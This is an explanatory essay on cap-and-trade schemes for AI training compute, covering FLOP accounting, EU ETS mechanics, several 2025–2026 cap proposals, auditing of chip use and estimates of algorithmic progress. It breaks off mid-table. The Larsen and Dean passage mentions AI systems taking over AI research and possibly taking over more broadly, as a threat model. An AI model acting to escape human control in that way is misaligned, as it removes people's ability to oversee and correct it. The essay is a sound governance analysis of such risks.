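# Tradable training-compute allowances: how to allocate them, bank them and revise the cap

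## How cap-and-trade works, and what training compute is

Under cap-and-trade, a public authority limits the total amount of an activity, divides the limit into allowances, and lets firms buy and sell them. Each firm must then hand in enough allowances to cover its own activity. Governments have used the method mainly against air pollution. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which limits carbon dioxide and some other greenhouse gases, has run since 2005 and was the world's first major carbon market, according to the European Environment Agency.

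The same method could limit the computation used to train advanced AI. A government, or a treaty body acting for several, would set a yearly limit on developers' total training computation, issue allowances for that amount and let developers trade them. No such market exists, although several proposals for compute caps appeared in 2025 and 2026. Sastry, Heim and colleagues had already raised the underlying idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things a government could do by controlling computation, though they disagreed about which items on the list were desirable.

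### Counting training compute

People in the field use "compute" to mean both hardware and the amount of calculation the hardware performs. An allowance would have to count the amount of calculation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

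A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives the compute of a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

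The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule uses only the active parameters.

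One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of its peak in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. It then performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need some 26 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running continuously for about ten weeks. Chip-hours are easy to find in a data centre's records, but they make a poor unit for an allowance because a faster chip does more in each hour. They are more useful for checking the parameter and token counts a developer reports. If those counts imply far less compute than the chip-hours do, an inspector has reason to ask why.

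Both calculations depend on which work is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and omit test runs and later fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the EU's AI Act counts more, including every activity meant to raise the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A narrow definition does little harm in a rough estimate, but in a market it would let developers expand any uncounted stage without buying allowances. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so the article's description of the later stages as needing far less compute than pre-training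 is out of date.

Running a trained model for its users, called inference, also takes compute. Each request needs little, but the total for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Much inference runs on the same kinds of chip as training. A cap on training compute does not cover inference, so it depends on an authority being able to tell the two apart inside a data centre.

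### Why regulators use compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute because chips are physical objects. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so an authority can find them. It can also deny someone access to chips, which is rarely possible with an algorithm. A small number of companies dominate several steps of chip production, including design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and a regulator can verify the amount afterwards. Since only very expensive runs use the most compute, a rule that applies only above a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

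The link between compute and what a model can do is looser. More training compute lowers a model's average prediction error smoothly and fairly regularly, but practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking and that the underlying skill improves gradually. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counters that all-or-nothing is often the measure that matters, as when a sum has to be exactly right. Either way, a regulator could not have worked out what the model could do from the FLOP count alone. Small specialised models can also be dangerous in a single field, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

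### The life of one allowance

In the EU ETS, one allowance gives the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The European Commission expresses the cap as a total number of allowances, which falls each year. A compute authority would need its own unit. If one allowance covered 10²⁴ FLOP, a total cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would make 1,000 allowances, and a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use 38 of them.

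Next the authority issues the allowance, either by auctioning it or by giving it away. The EU gives some allowances to industries that might otherwise move production abroad and auctions the rest, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's *Emissions trading in the EU*. The first holder can keep the allowance for its own use or sell it, and it may change hands many times. Trading gives the allowance a public price. The average at EU auctions in 2025 was €73.43, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

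Cap-and-trade depends on measuring each firm's emissions. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the yearly routine. An operator needs an approved monitoring plan before the period starts. After the year ends, it draws up an emissions report, has an accredited verifier check it, and submits it by 31 March. By 30 September it must surrender allowances equal to its emissions, and nobody can use them again. For compute, the report would list training runs and the FLOP each used, and the verifier could compare it with the data centre's chip-hours.

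An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty and still owes the missing allowances, according to Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the first years of the EU ETS, the penalty was €40 per tonne, according to the German authority DEHSt. It rose to €100 in the second trading period and has increased with consumer prices since 2013. At 2025 prices, a missing tonne costs an operator more than €173, compared with about €73 for buying the allowance on time.

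This arrangement suits carbon dioxide better than it would suit compute. If a power station exceeds its allowances this year and makes up the shortfall next year, its total emissions over the two years still match its allowances. But a developer that exceeds its allowances has a trained model, and surrendering allowances later does not remove it. A compute authority would therefore have good reason to make developers hold the allowances before starting a large run, even if they formally surrendered them afterwards.

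### What trade adds

An authority could also give each firm a fixed limit and forbid trading, and the total would be the same. The argument for trading is that it meets that total at a lower cost, because cutting back costs some firms more than others.

Suppose developers A and B would each use ten units of compute this year without a cap. The authority issues 14 allowances, seven to each, so together they must give up six units. Giving up a unit may mean training a smaller model, releasing it later, or spending engineers' time on getting the same result from less compute. Each further unit costs more to give up, because a developer drops its least valuable experiments first. Suppose A's first unit costs €10 million, its second €20 million, its third €30 million and so on. B has more valuable uses for its compute, so its units cost €40 million, €80 million, €120 million and so on.

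Without trade, each developer gives up three units. A loses €60 million and B loses €240 million, for a total of €300 million. If they can trade, B would pay up to €120 million for an allowance that spared it the third cut and up to €80 million for one that spared it the second. A would have to make a fourth and a fifth cut to free those two allowances, at a cost of €40 million and €50 million. Suppose they agree on a price of €65 million per allowance.

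| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Units A gives up | 3 | 5 |
| Units B gives up | 3 | 1 |
| A's net cost | €60 million | €150 million − €130 million = €20 million |
| B's net cost | €240 million | €40 million + €130 million = €170 million |
| Total cost | €300 million | €190 million |
| Total compute used | 14 units | 14 units |

The firms stop trading after two allowances because a third would cost A €60 million to free and would save B only €40 million. The authority does not need to know either firm's costs, which is much of the method's appeal to economists.

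Who ends up with the allowances matters for compute in a way it doesn't for carbon dioxide, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted. After the trade, B uses nine units of compute instead of seven, and it may put all nine into one larger and more capable model. Trade tends to move compute towards the developer that values it most, which may well be the one at the frontier. An aggregate cap does not stop that developer from concentrating its compute in one model. Only a per-run ceiling, a limit on the size of any single training run, would do so. The example also assumes that neither side can dictate the price, which is reasonable in a market with thousands of installations but doubtful when a handful of companies do most of the largest training runs.

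### The EU ETS in outline

The EU ETS began in 2005 with power generation and energy-intensive industry, and added aviation in 2012 and shipping in 2024. It operates in all EU countries and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and has been linked to the Swiss system since 2020. Its rules have changed from one trading phase to the next. A pilot phase ran from 2005 to 2007, the second phase from 2008 to 2012 and the third from 2013 to 2020. The present phase runs to 2030 and aims to cut emissions to 62% below their 2005 level. Emissions from the covered sectors have fallen by more than 50% since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. In 2025, the latest year with a figure, they fell by 2%, according to the Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026). Industrial installations cut their emissions by 3.3% that year while aviation's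 grew slightly, and the total stayed below the cap, according to EUbusiness' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell 1.6 pct in 2025* (2026). The European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System* attributes the 51% drop at power stations and factories between 2005 and 2024 partly to carbon pricing and partly to fuel switching and other climate policies, including support for renewable energy.

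### Compute rules so far

Existing laws use compute more simply, as a threshold above which a model's developer takes on certain duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first example. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times that amount. California's governor vetoed one bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in 2025.

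A rough measure is enough for this purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork. A quota would depend much more on the measure's accuracy, because every FLOP under it would carry a price. These laws let a developer above the threshold train as many models as it can pay for, of any size, as long as it carries out the required duties. No compute rule in force sets an aggregate cap or gives anyone a tradable share of one.

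## Compute caps proposed so far and what each would limit

Six proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit compute itself, instead of using it to select models for closer scrutiny. Depending on the proposal, the limit applies to the compute used in large training runs, the power used to answer users, the share of a company's chips used for research, a country's stock of chips, or the size of a single training run. Only three proposals include trading.

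### Allowances for training, or for inference

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes the scheme closest to a market in training compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would obtain tradable permits counted in units of compute, and a risk multiplier would adjust how many permits each run needs. Independent evaluators would examine the developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse, and a developer that did well would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and permit auction revenue could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

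The short article gives no figure for the cap, the length of the period or the multiplier. Christoph admits that it would be hard to define a high-stakes run and to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold. The threshold matters because the scheme would not charge for compute below it.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap on inference for consumers but not on training. Every year a governing body would give free allowances to companies whose computation exceeds a set amount. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Each allowance would cover an amount of power, such as one megawatt, so companies with more efficient chips and models could do more computation per allowance. The proposal is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

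Bornstein and Bedi reject a blanket cap on development as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They argue that inference is a better target because it brings in most of the revenue of companies like OpenAI and causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. From 2025 figures, they estimate that OpenAI handled 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That is not far below the 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest training runs were then approaching.

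This scheme would do little to slow AI development and might even speed it up. A developer short of inference allowances could move its chips to training, which would require none. A company's free allocation would also grow with its own computation, so the total would not be firm and the scheme would work more like an efficiency standard for data centres than a cap.

### What risk weights do to the total

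Christoph's multiplier also loosens or tightens the cap. Suppose a developer must surrender allowances equal to its compute multiplied by its risk weight. If the regulator issues 100 allowances and the average weight is 0.8, developers can use 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 units of compute.

| Average risk weight | Compute that 100 allowances cover |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80 units |
| 1.0 | 100 units |
| 0.8 | 125 units |
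| 0.5 | 200 units |

The average weight here is taken over units of compute, so it can differ from the average over developers. Suppose two developers hold 50 allowances each. The first has a weight of 0.6 and can use 83 units of compute, while the second has a weight of 1.2 and can use 42. Together they use 125 units with 100 allowances, so the average weight is 0.8, whereas the average over the two developers is 0.9.

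Trading would raise total compute use further. One allowance covers 1.67 units for the first developer and 0.83 for the second, so if both value a unit of compute equally, the first would pay up to twice as much for an allowance. If it bought all 100 allowances, it could use 167 units.

When allowances are weighted by risk, a cap of 100 allowances permits more than 100 units of compute if the average weight is below 1. If the regulator means to limit risk, the system works as intended, because compute multiplied by weight always comes to 100. But this holds only if a unit at weight 0.6 carries half the risk of a unit at weight 1.2, and no evaluation can measure risk that finely. If the regulator means to limit compute, it has to issue fewer allowances. Expecting an average weight of 0.8, it would issue 80 to permit 100 units. The limit would then depend on that forecast. If developers brought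 the average down to 0.6, those 80 allowances would cover 133 units.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer would need to hold its allowances before the training run starts, when evaluators have no model to test yet. The initial weight would have to be based on the developer's security, its safeguards and the behaviour of its earlier models. Christoph points to banking, where regulators already make banks hold more capital against riskier assets and face similar trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement. But bank regulators have long records of loan defaults, and there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models.

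### Limits on the share that goes to research

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has proposed limits on how each company divides its compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) lists options for American regulation, beginning with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute on inference for customers. To let training resume, it could require each company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training better models.

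A company would have to publish all the code and results from the compute it counts toward the safety minimum, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, and a company that used the compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimums. Lifland and colleagues also suggest two rules that do not limit compute. One would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge.

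*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) would limit what it calls capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. This category is much broader than training compute. It includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating training data, and the company's own use of AI systems for any of this work. In the paper's illustration, a company that uses about two-thirds of its compute for capabilities research cuts that to a fifth and moves most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean address the plan to companies first and expect that a government could later make it compulsory.

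Larsen and Dean estimate that the 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. They call the estimate rough, and it is untested because no company has tried such a cap. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so governments would have to use that year to put a longer-lasting regime in place.

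### Plan A

One candidate for that regime is *Plan A*, a policy recommendation written as a story, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, open their data centres to each other's inspectors and delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040.

Plan A caps hardware. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes passages in which the participating countries let their production of computing hardware and robots grow at most fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of a podcast about the plan, give a lower limit of one doubling a year. Under the plan, the United States has caps by 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents (chips that together can do the work of 5 billion Nvidia H100s). Permits are scarce by then, and a robot permit costs around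 $200,000. Governments sell the permits, reportedly by auction, and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend.

Five billion H100-equivalents is a very loose limit. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the American stock could perform about 6 × 10³¹, enough for 1.6 million training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan yet set out in detail. The hardware market in the story mainly distributes very fast growth and the income from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote a small part of the plan, explains that a separate ceiling on model capabilities holds back superintelligence, and that the United States and China raise this ceiling together.

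Phones and laptops stay outside the cap at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains why, citing Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to assemble in secret. Cap-and-trade for consumer chips is a fallback if production heads toward about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Manufacturers could instead redesign the chips so they cannot train AI, and a government could leave those chips uncapped while limiting the rest.

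### A ceiling on every run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and have inspectors monitor runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. It includes a procedure for changing both thresholds. The treaty is meant to delay superintelligence, which MIRI considers a threat to human survival, until people know how to develop it safely.

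A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would set the limit at a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as the ban would permit. A thousand H100s would reach the limit in about a month, and ten would reach 10²² FLOP in the same time. The ban would leave developers nothing to trade, because one developer's permitted run would not reduce anyone else's right to train.

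| Proposal | What it limits | Period | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk | Fixed periods of unstated length | Yes |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for consumer inference | One year | Yes, with saving |
| Lifland and colleagues | Compute left after minimum shares for customers (70%) and published safety work (25%) | Open-ended, with adjustable shares | No |
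| Larsen and Dean | Capabilities research, to 15% of a company's compute | From January 2027 | No |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Growth in computing hardware and robots | Yearly, in the 2030s | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Any single training run, to 10²⁴ FLOP | Until superintelligence can be developed safely | No |

### Total, ceiling and share compared

Under an aggregate cap, developers can divide the total among training runs as they like. A cap of 1,000 allowances at 10²⁴ FLOP each would cover 1,000 runs at MIRI's ceiling, 26 runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, or a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. All three comply with the cap, but anyone worried mainly about the most capable model would consider the single run far worse.

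A per-run ceiling limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP and 50 developers each complete 40 runs of that size in a year. Together they use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the aggregate cap in the previous example, without breaking the rule. Smaller runs matter because developers use them to test ideas, and the better algorithms they find allow later runs under the ceiling to produce more capable models. The rule also has to define where one run ends and another begins. Developers often continue training an existing model, so the rule would have to count the compute already used to train it.

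The main advantage of a share cap such as Larsen and Dean's is that it covers both small experiments and large runs. It also lets a company keep all its chips busy and earning money. But the permitted amount rises with the size of the company's fleet. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and 15% of that is 1.8 × 10²⁷. A company could use the whole amount for one run and exceed the aggregate cap in the earlier example by 80%. Reducing research's share of compute from 66% to 15% cuts a company's research compute to less than a quarter of its old level, but if the fleet doubled every year, research compute would return to that level in a little over two years.

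Companies also could not trade percentage points, because a point represents more chips in a larger fleet. If a company with 100,000 chips sold five points to a company with a million, the seller would give up 5,000 chips' worth of research and the buyer would gain 50,000. To keep the total constant, the authority would have to convert each share into a fixed amount of compute, which would make the policy an aggregate cap.

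A tradable system needs an aggregate cap to make allowances scarce, and it can also limit each run so that no single one uses them all. With 1,000 allowances and a limit of 50 per run, using them all would take at least 20 runs. Developers could still trade freely, though the largest would have less reason to buy. The economic loss from a per-run limit depends on how much more valuable one large run is than several medium ones, which the developers know but the authority does not.

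### Auditing how companies use their chips

All of these limits require a reliable record of how a company has used its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching the chips off, needs such a record. Even a rule that only requires safety measures fails if a company can ignore it on unmonitored hardware. Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular public reports on how a company has used its compute, checked by an outside auditor.

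In Larsen and Dean's procedure, the company logs every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours and the person or account responsible. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. The sorting is the weakest step because, as Larsen and Dean concede, they cannot crisply define capabilities research. They count projects that benefit both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

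In their full proposal online, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the overall division of compute, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample, weighted towards larger projects, of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. At first the report could be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers. They want to move it as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures.

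According to Lifland, the auditor must establish that the chips it can see did the work the company reported and that the company has no others. An accredited verifier in the EU ETS has a similar task but only signs off a tonnage once a year, whereas the compute auditor must also judge what the compute was used for. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the cap, could really be using 21%, or two-fifths more. Auditing a market in training compute would be somewhat easier, because it is simpler to recognise a large training run than to decide what counts as capabilities research.

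### The case against capping training

Critics of a cap first object that limiting training would delay useful improvements in models for everyone. Bornstein and Bedi, who support a cap on inference, set out the broader objection that regulation slows growth. They cite an estimate that regulatory restrictions lowered economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. That figure covers accumulated rules across the economy, so it is weak evidence about the effect of one cap on a few companies. The objection that a cap would hold back research is harder to dismiss, because a cap is meant to hold back some research.

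A more specific worry is national security, because a country that limits its own developers may fall behind one that does not. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American limit would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and might steal their algorithms. This reply depends on American research being ahead. If Chinese developers had equally good research of their own, they would lose little from an American cap and could overtake American developers.

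Compute caps also target harm only indirectly. Christoph grants that "compute is not harm". Unless the regulator adds risk weights, a run that predicts the weather needs as many allowances as an equally large run that produces a dangerous model. Scarcity also encourages developers to find legitimate ways around it. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls on chips pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that one of them, DeepSeek, matched frontier models at a fraction of the training cost. They welcome that effect, but it would weaken a cap meant to slow capabilities.

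A related objection is that progress held back by a cap can arrive later in a burst. Lifland warns that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers will keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and models may improve suddenly once the runs go ahead. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has the reverse worry about Plan A, the Windfall Trust reports. Under that plan, countries restrain algorithms while hardware piles up like "dry tinder", so any intelligence explosion after the agreement collapsed would go much faster. The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main danger. It argues that what people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts may matter more, and that a delay gives them time to learn. Lifland's and Davidson's warnings apply most strongly to a limit on one input alone, such as hardware or algorithms, and to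 any limit that might end abruptly.

International limits often end. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive, so a cap that lasted too long would favour whoever had cheated. Plan A would therefore let AI advance as fast as safety permits and finish within a decade or two.

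Seb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks Plan A is too heavy-handed because central control over compute and research directions leaves too little room to experiment. A plain aggregate cap with trading avoids part of that problem, since the authority sets only the total and developers decide what to train. The authority regains some control each time it adds a risk weight, a list of high-stakes runs or a definition of safety research.

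## What a fixed amount of compute buys as chips and algorithms improve

A cap fixed at a total of 10²⁷ FLOP allows more capable models every year, because better algorithms and training data produce a more capable model from the same compute. Better chips give a developer more FLOP for its money, but they don't increase the total a FLOP cap allows. A cap measured in chip-hours, megawatts or money loosens as both chips and algorithms improve.

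### Better chips and the price of an allowance

The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about the same rate, a factor of 1.5 a year, for the past six decades.

Under a FLOP cap, this progress makes allowances more expensive. Cheaper computation makes more projects worthwhile, so developers compete harder for the same number of allowances. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs €2. The 10²⁴ FLOP that one allowance covers take about 700,000 chip-hours, or €1.4 million. If the least valuable training that still fits under the cap is worth €5 million per allowance, its developer would pay up to €3.6 million for the allowance. A year later the same computation costs €0.9 million, so the developer would pay up to €4.1 million. After five years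 the figures are €0.2 million and €4.8 million. Developers use as much compute as before, but most of what they pay for it goes to whoever sells the allowances. In this example, cheaper chips alone could never push the price above €5 million, but better algorithms could, by making each FLOP more valuable.

If allowances covered money spent on chips, the amount of compute they permit would grow as chips improved. If FLOP per dollar rises 49% a year, the same budget buys 7.3 times as many FLOP after five years. A cap on chip-hours loosens as chips get faster, and a cap on megawatts loosens as they become more energy-efficient. Developers would also replace old chips sooner, because newer ones would do more computation per allowance.

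Software can also loosen a chip-hour cap. The estimates so far assume that a chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. If engineers raise that to 60%, each chip-hour yields 50% more FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one step of a language model's calculations. It saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so under a FLOP cap a developer using it would save money but need just as many allowances.

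### Precision and H100-equivalents

FLOP are not a perfectly fixed unit either, because chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact but arithmetic faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the authority counts every operation as one FLOP, a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 finishes sooner but needs as many allowances as before. If the authority counts an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP, the same allowances cover twice as many operations. Careful 8-bit training loses little quality, so the developer could do nearly twice as much useful training. Counting every operation equally is harder to exploit. The rule should also cover integer operations, as Executive Order 14110 did, because they can replace some floating-point work.

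When an auditor converts hardware records into H100-equivalent hours, the unit is in principle a fixed amount of work, unlike a plain chip-hour, which yields more work as chips improve. The hard part is setting the exchange rate between different chips, such as the Nvidia GB200 and H100, Google TPU v7 and Amazon Trainium2 in the sample log from Larsen and Dean's proposal. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 may do more or less than twice the useful work, depending on its memory and its connections to other chips.

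Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A conversion based on arithmetic speed alone would have understated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of almost 1.8. The figures describe inference, but they also matter for training, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference to generate the model's attempts.

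An authority could instead limit the combined speed of the chips a developer owns. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, enough for five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. A chip registry with location checks could enforce such a limit, whereas a FLOP cap requires developers to use a monitored cloud or chips with a built-in counter. But developers could still get more training compute by running their chips for longer, and a limit on ownership also restricts inference. FLOP remain the best unit for a market in training compute, with chip records as a check.

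### Effective compute

No choice of hardware unit deals with better algorithms. To describe their effect, researchers use effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If one FLOP yields g times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before, then:

effective compute after t years = cap × gᵗ

With g = 3, developers who use 10²⁷ FLOP five years from now could match what would take 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's algorithms. The result is extremely sensitive to g:

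| Years after the cap starts | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times the cap | 3 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 3.4 times | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 7.6 times | 243 times | 100,000 times |

The same growth makes a saved allowance more powerful and is the main reason to consider indexing the cap to g. If the allowances limited spending instead of FLOP, five years of better chips would multiply the middle figure in the last row by another 7.3, to about 1,800.

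Better algorithms also weaken any threshold below which runs need no allowances. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 10,000 H100s for a month. At g = 3, the same result five years later needs about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 40 H100s for a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that an authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were enough for such training, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether.

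### Estimates of g

The usual figure of about three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating each model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its date. The compute needed for a given error fell by half roughly every eight months. This historical figure covers only pre-training and rests on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The developers with the most compute often had the best methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

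A second method tracks the smallest amount of compute that has reached a fixed level of capability. Using models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that this amount falls 16-fold a year by the median trend and about 60-fold by a weighted average. These figures include post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When the first model to reach a level uses far too much compute, the next one looks like a breakthrough. The trend is still relevant to a cap because it shows how little compute others need to catch up, but it exaggerates how fast the best algorithms improve.

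Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing the compute used by two similarly capable models can produce absurd numbers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried such comparisons and found annual reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10. The paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Its main statistical estimate was a reduction of about six times a year.

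Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different developers. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Used together, they reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han think much of the gap between this and Ho's estimate comes from improvements that help only larger models or longer texts.

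Inference prices provide separate evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calculates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Using only open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes a roughly threefold annual fall to algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this figure with three estimates from training to get about 2.5 times a year, although the estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

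Recent guesses that include post-training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho puts progress across all of training at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho warns that this guess could change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
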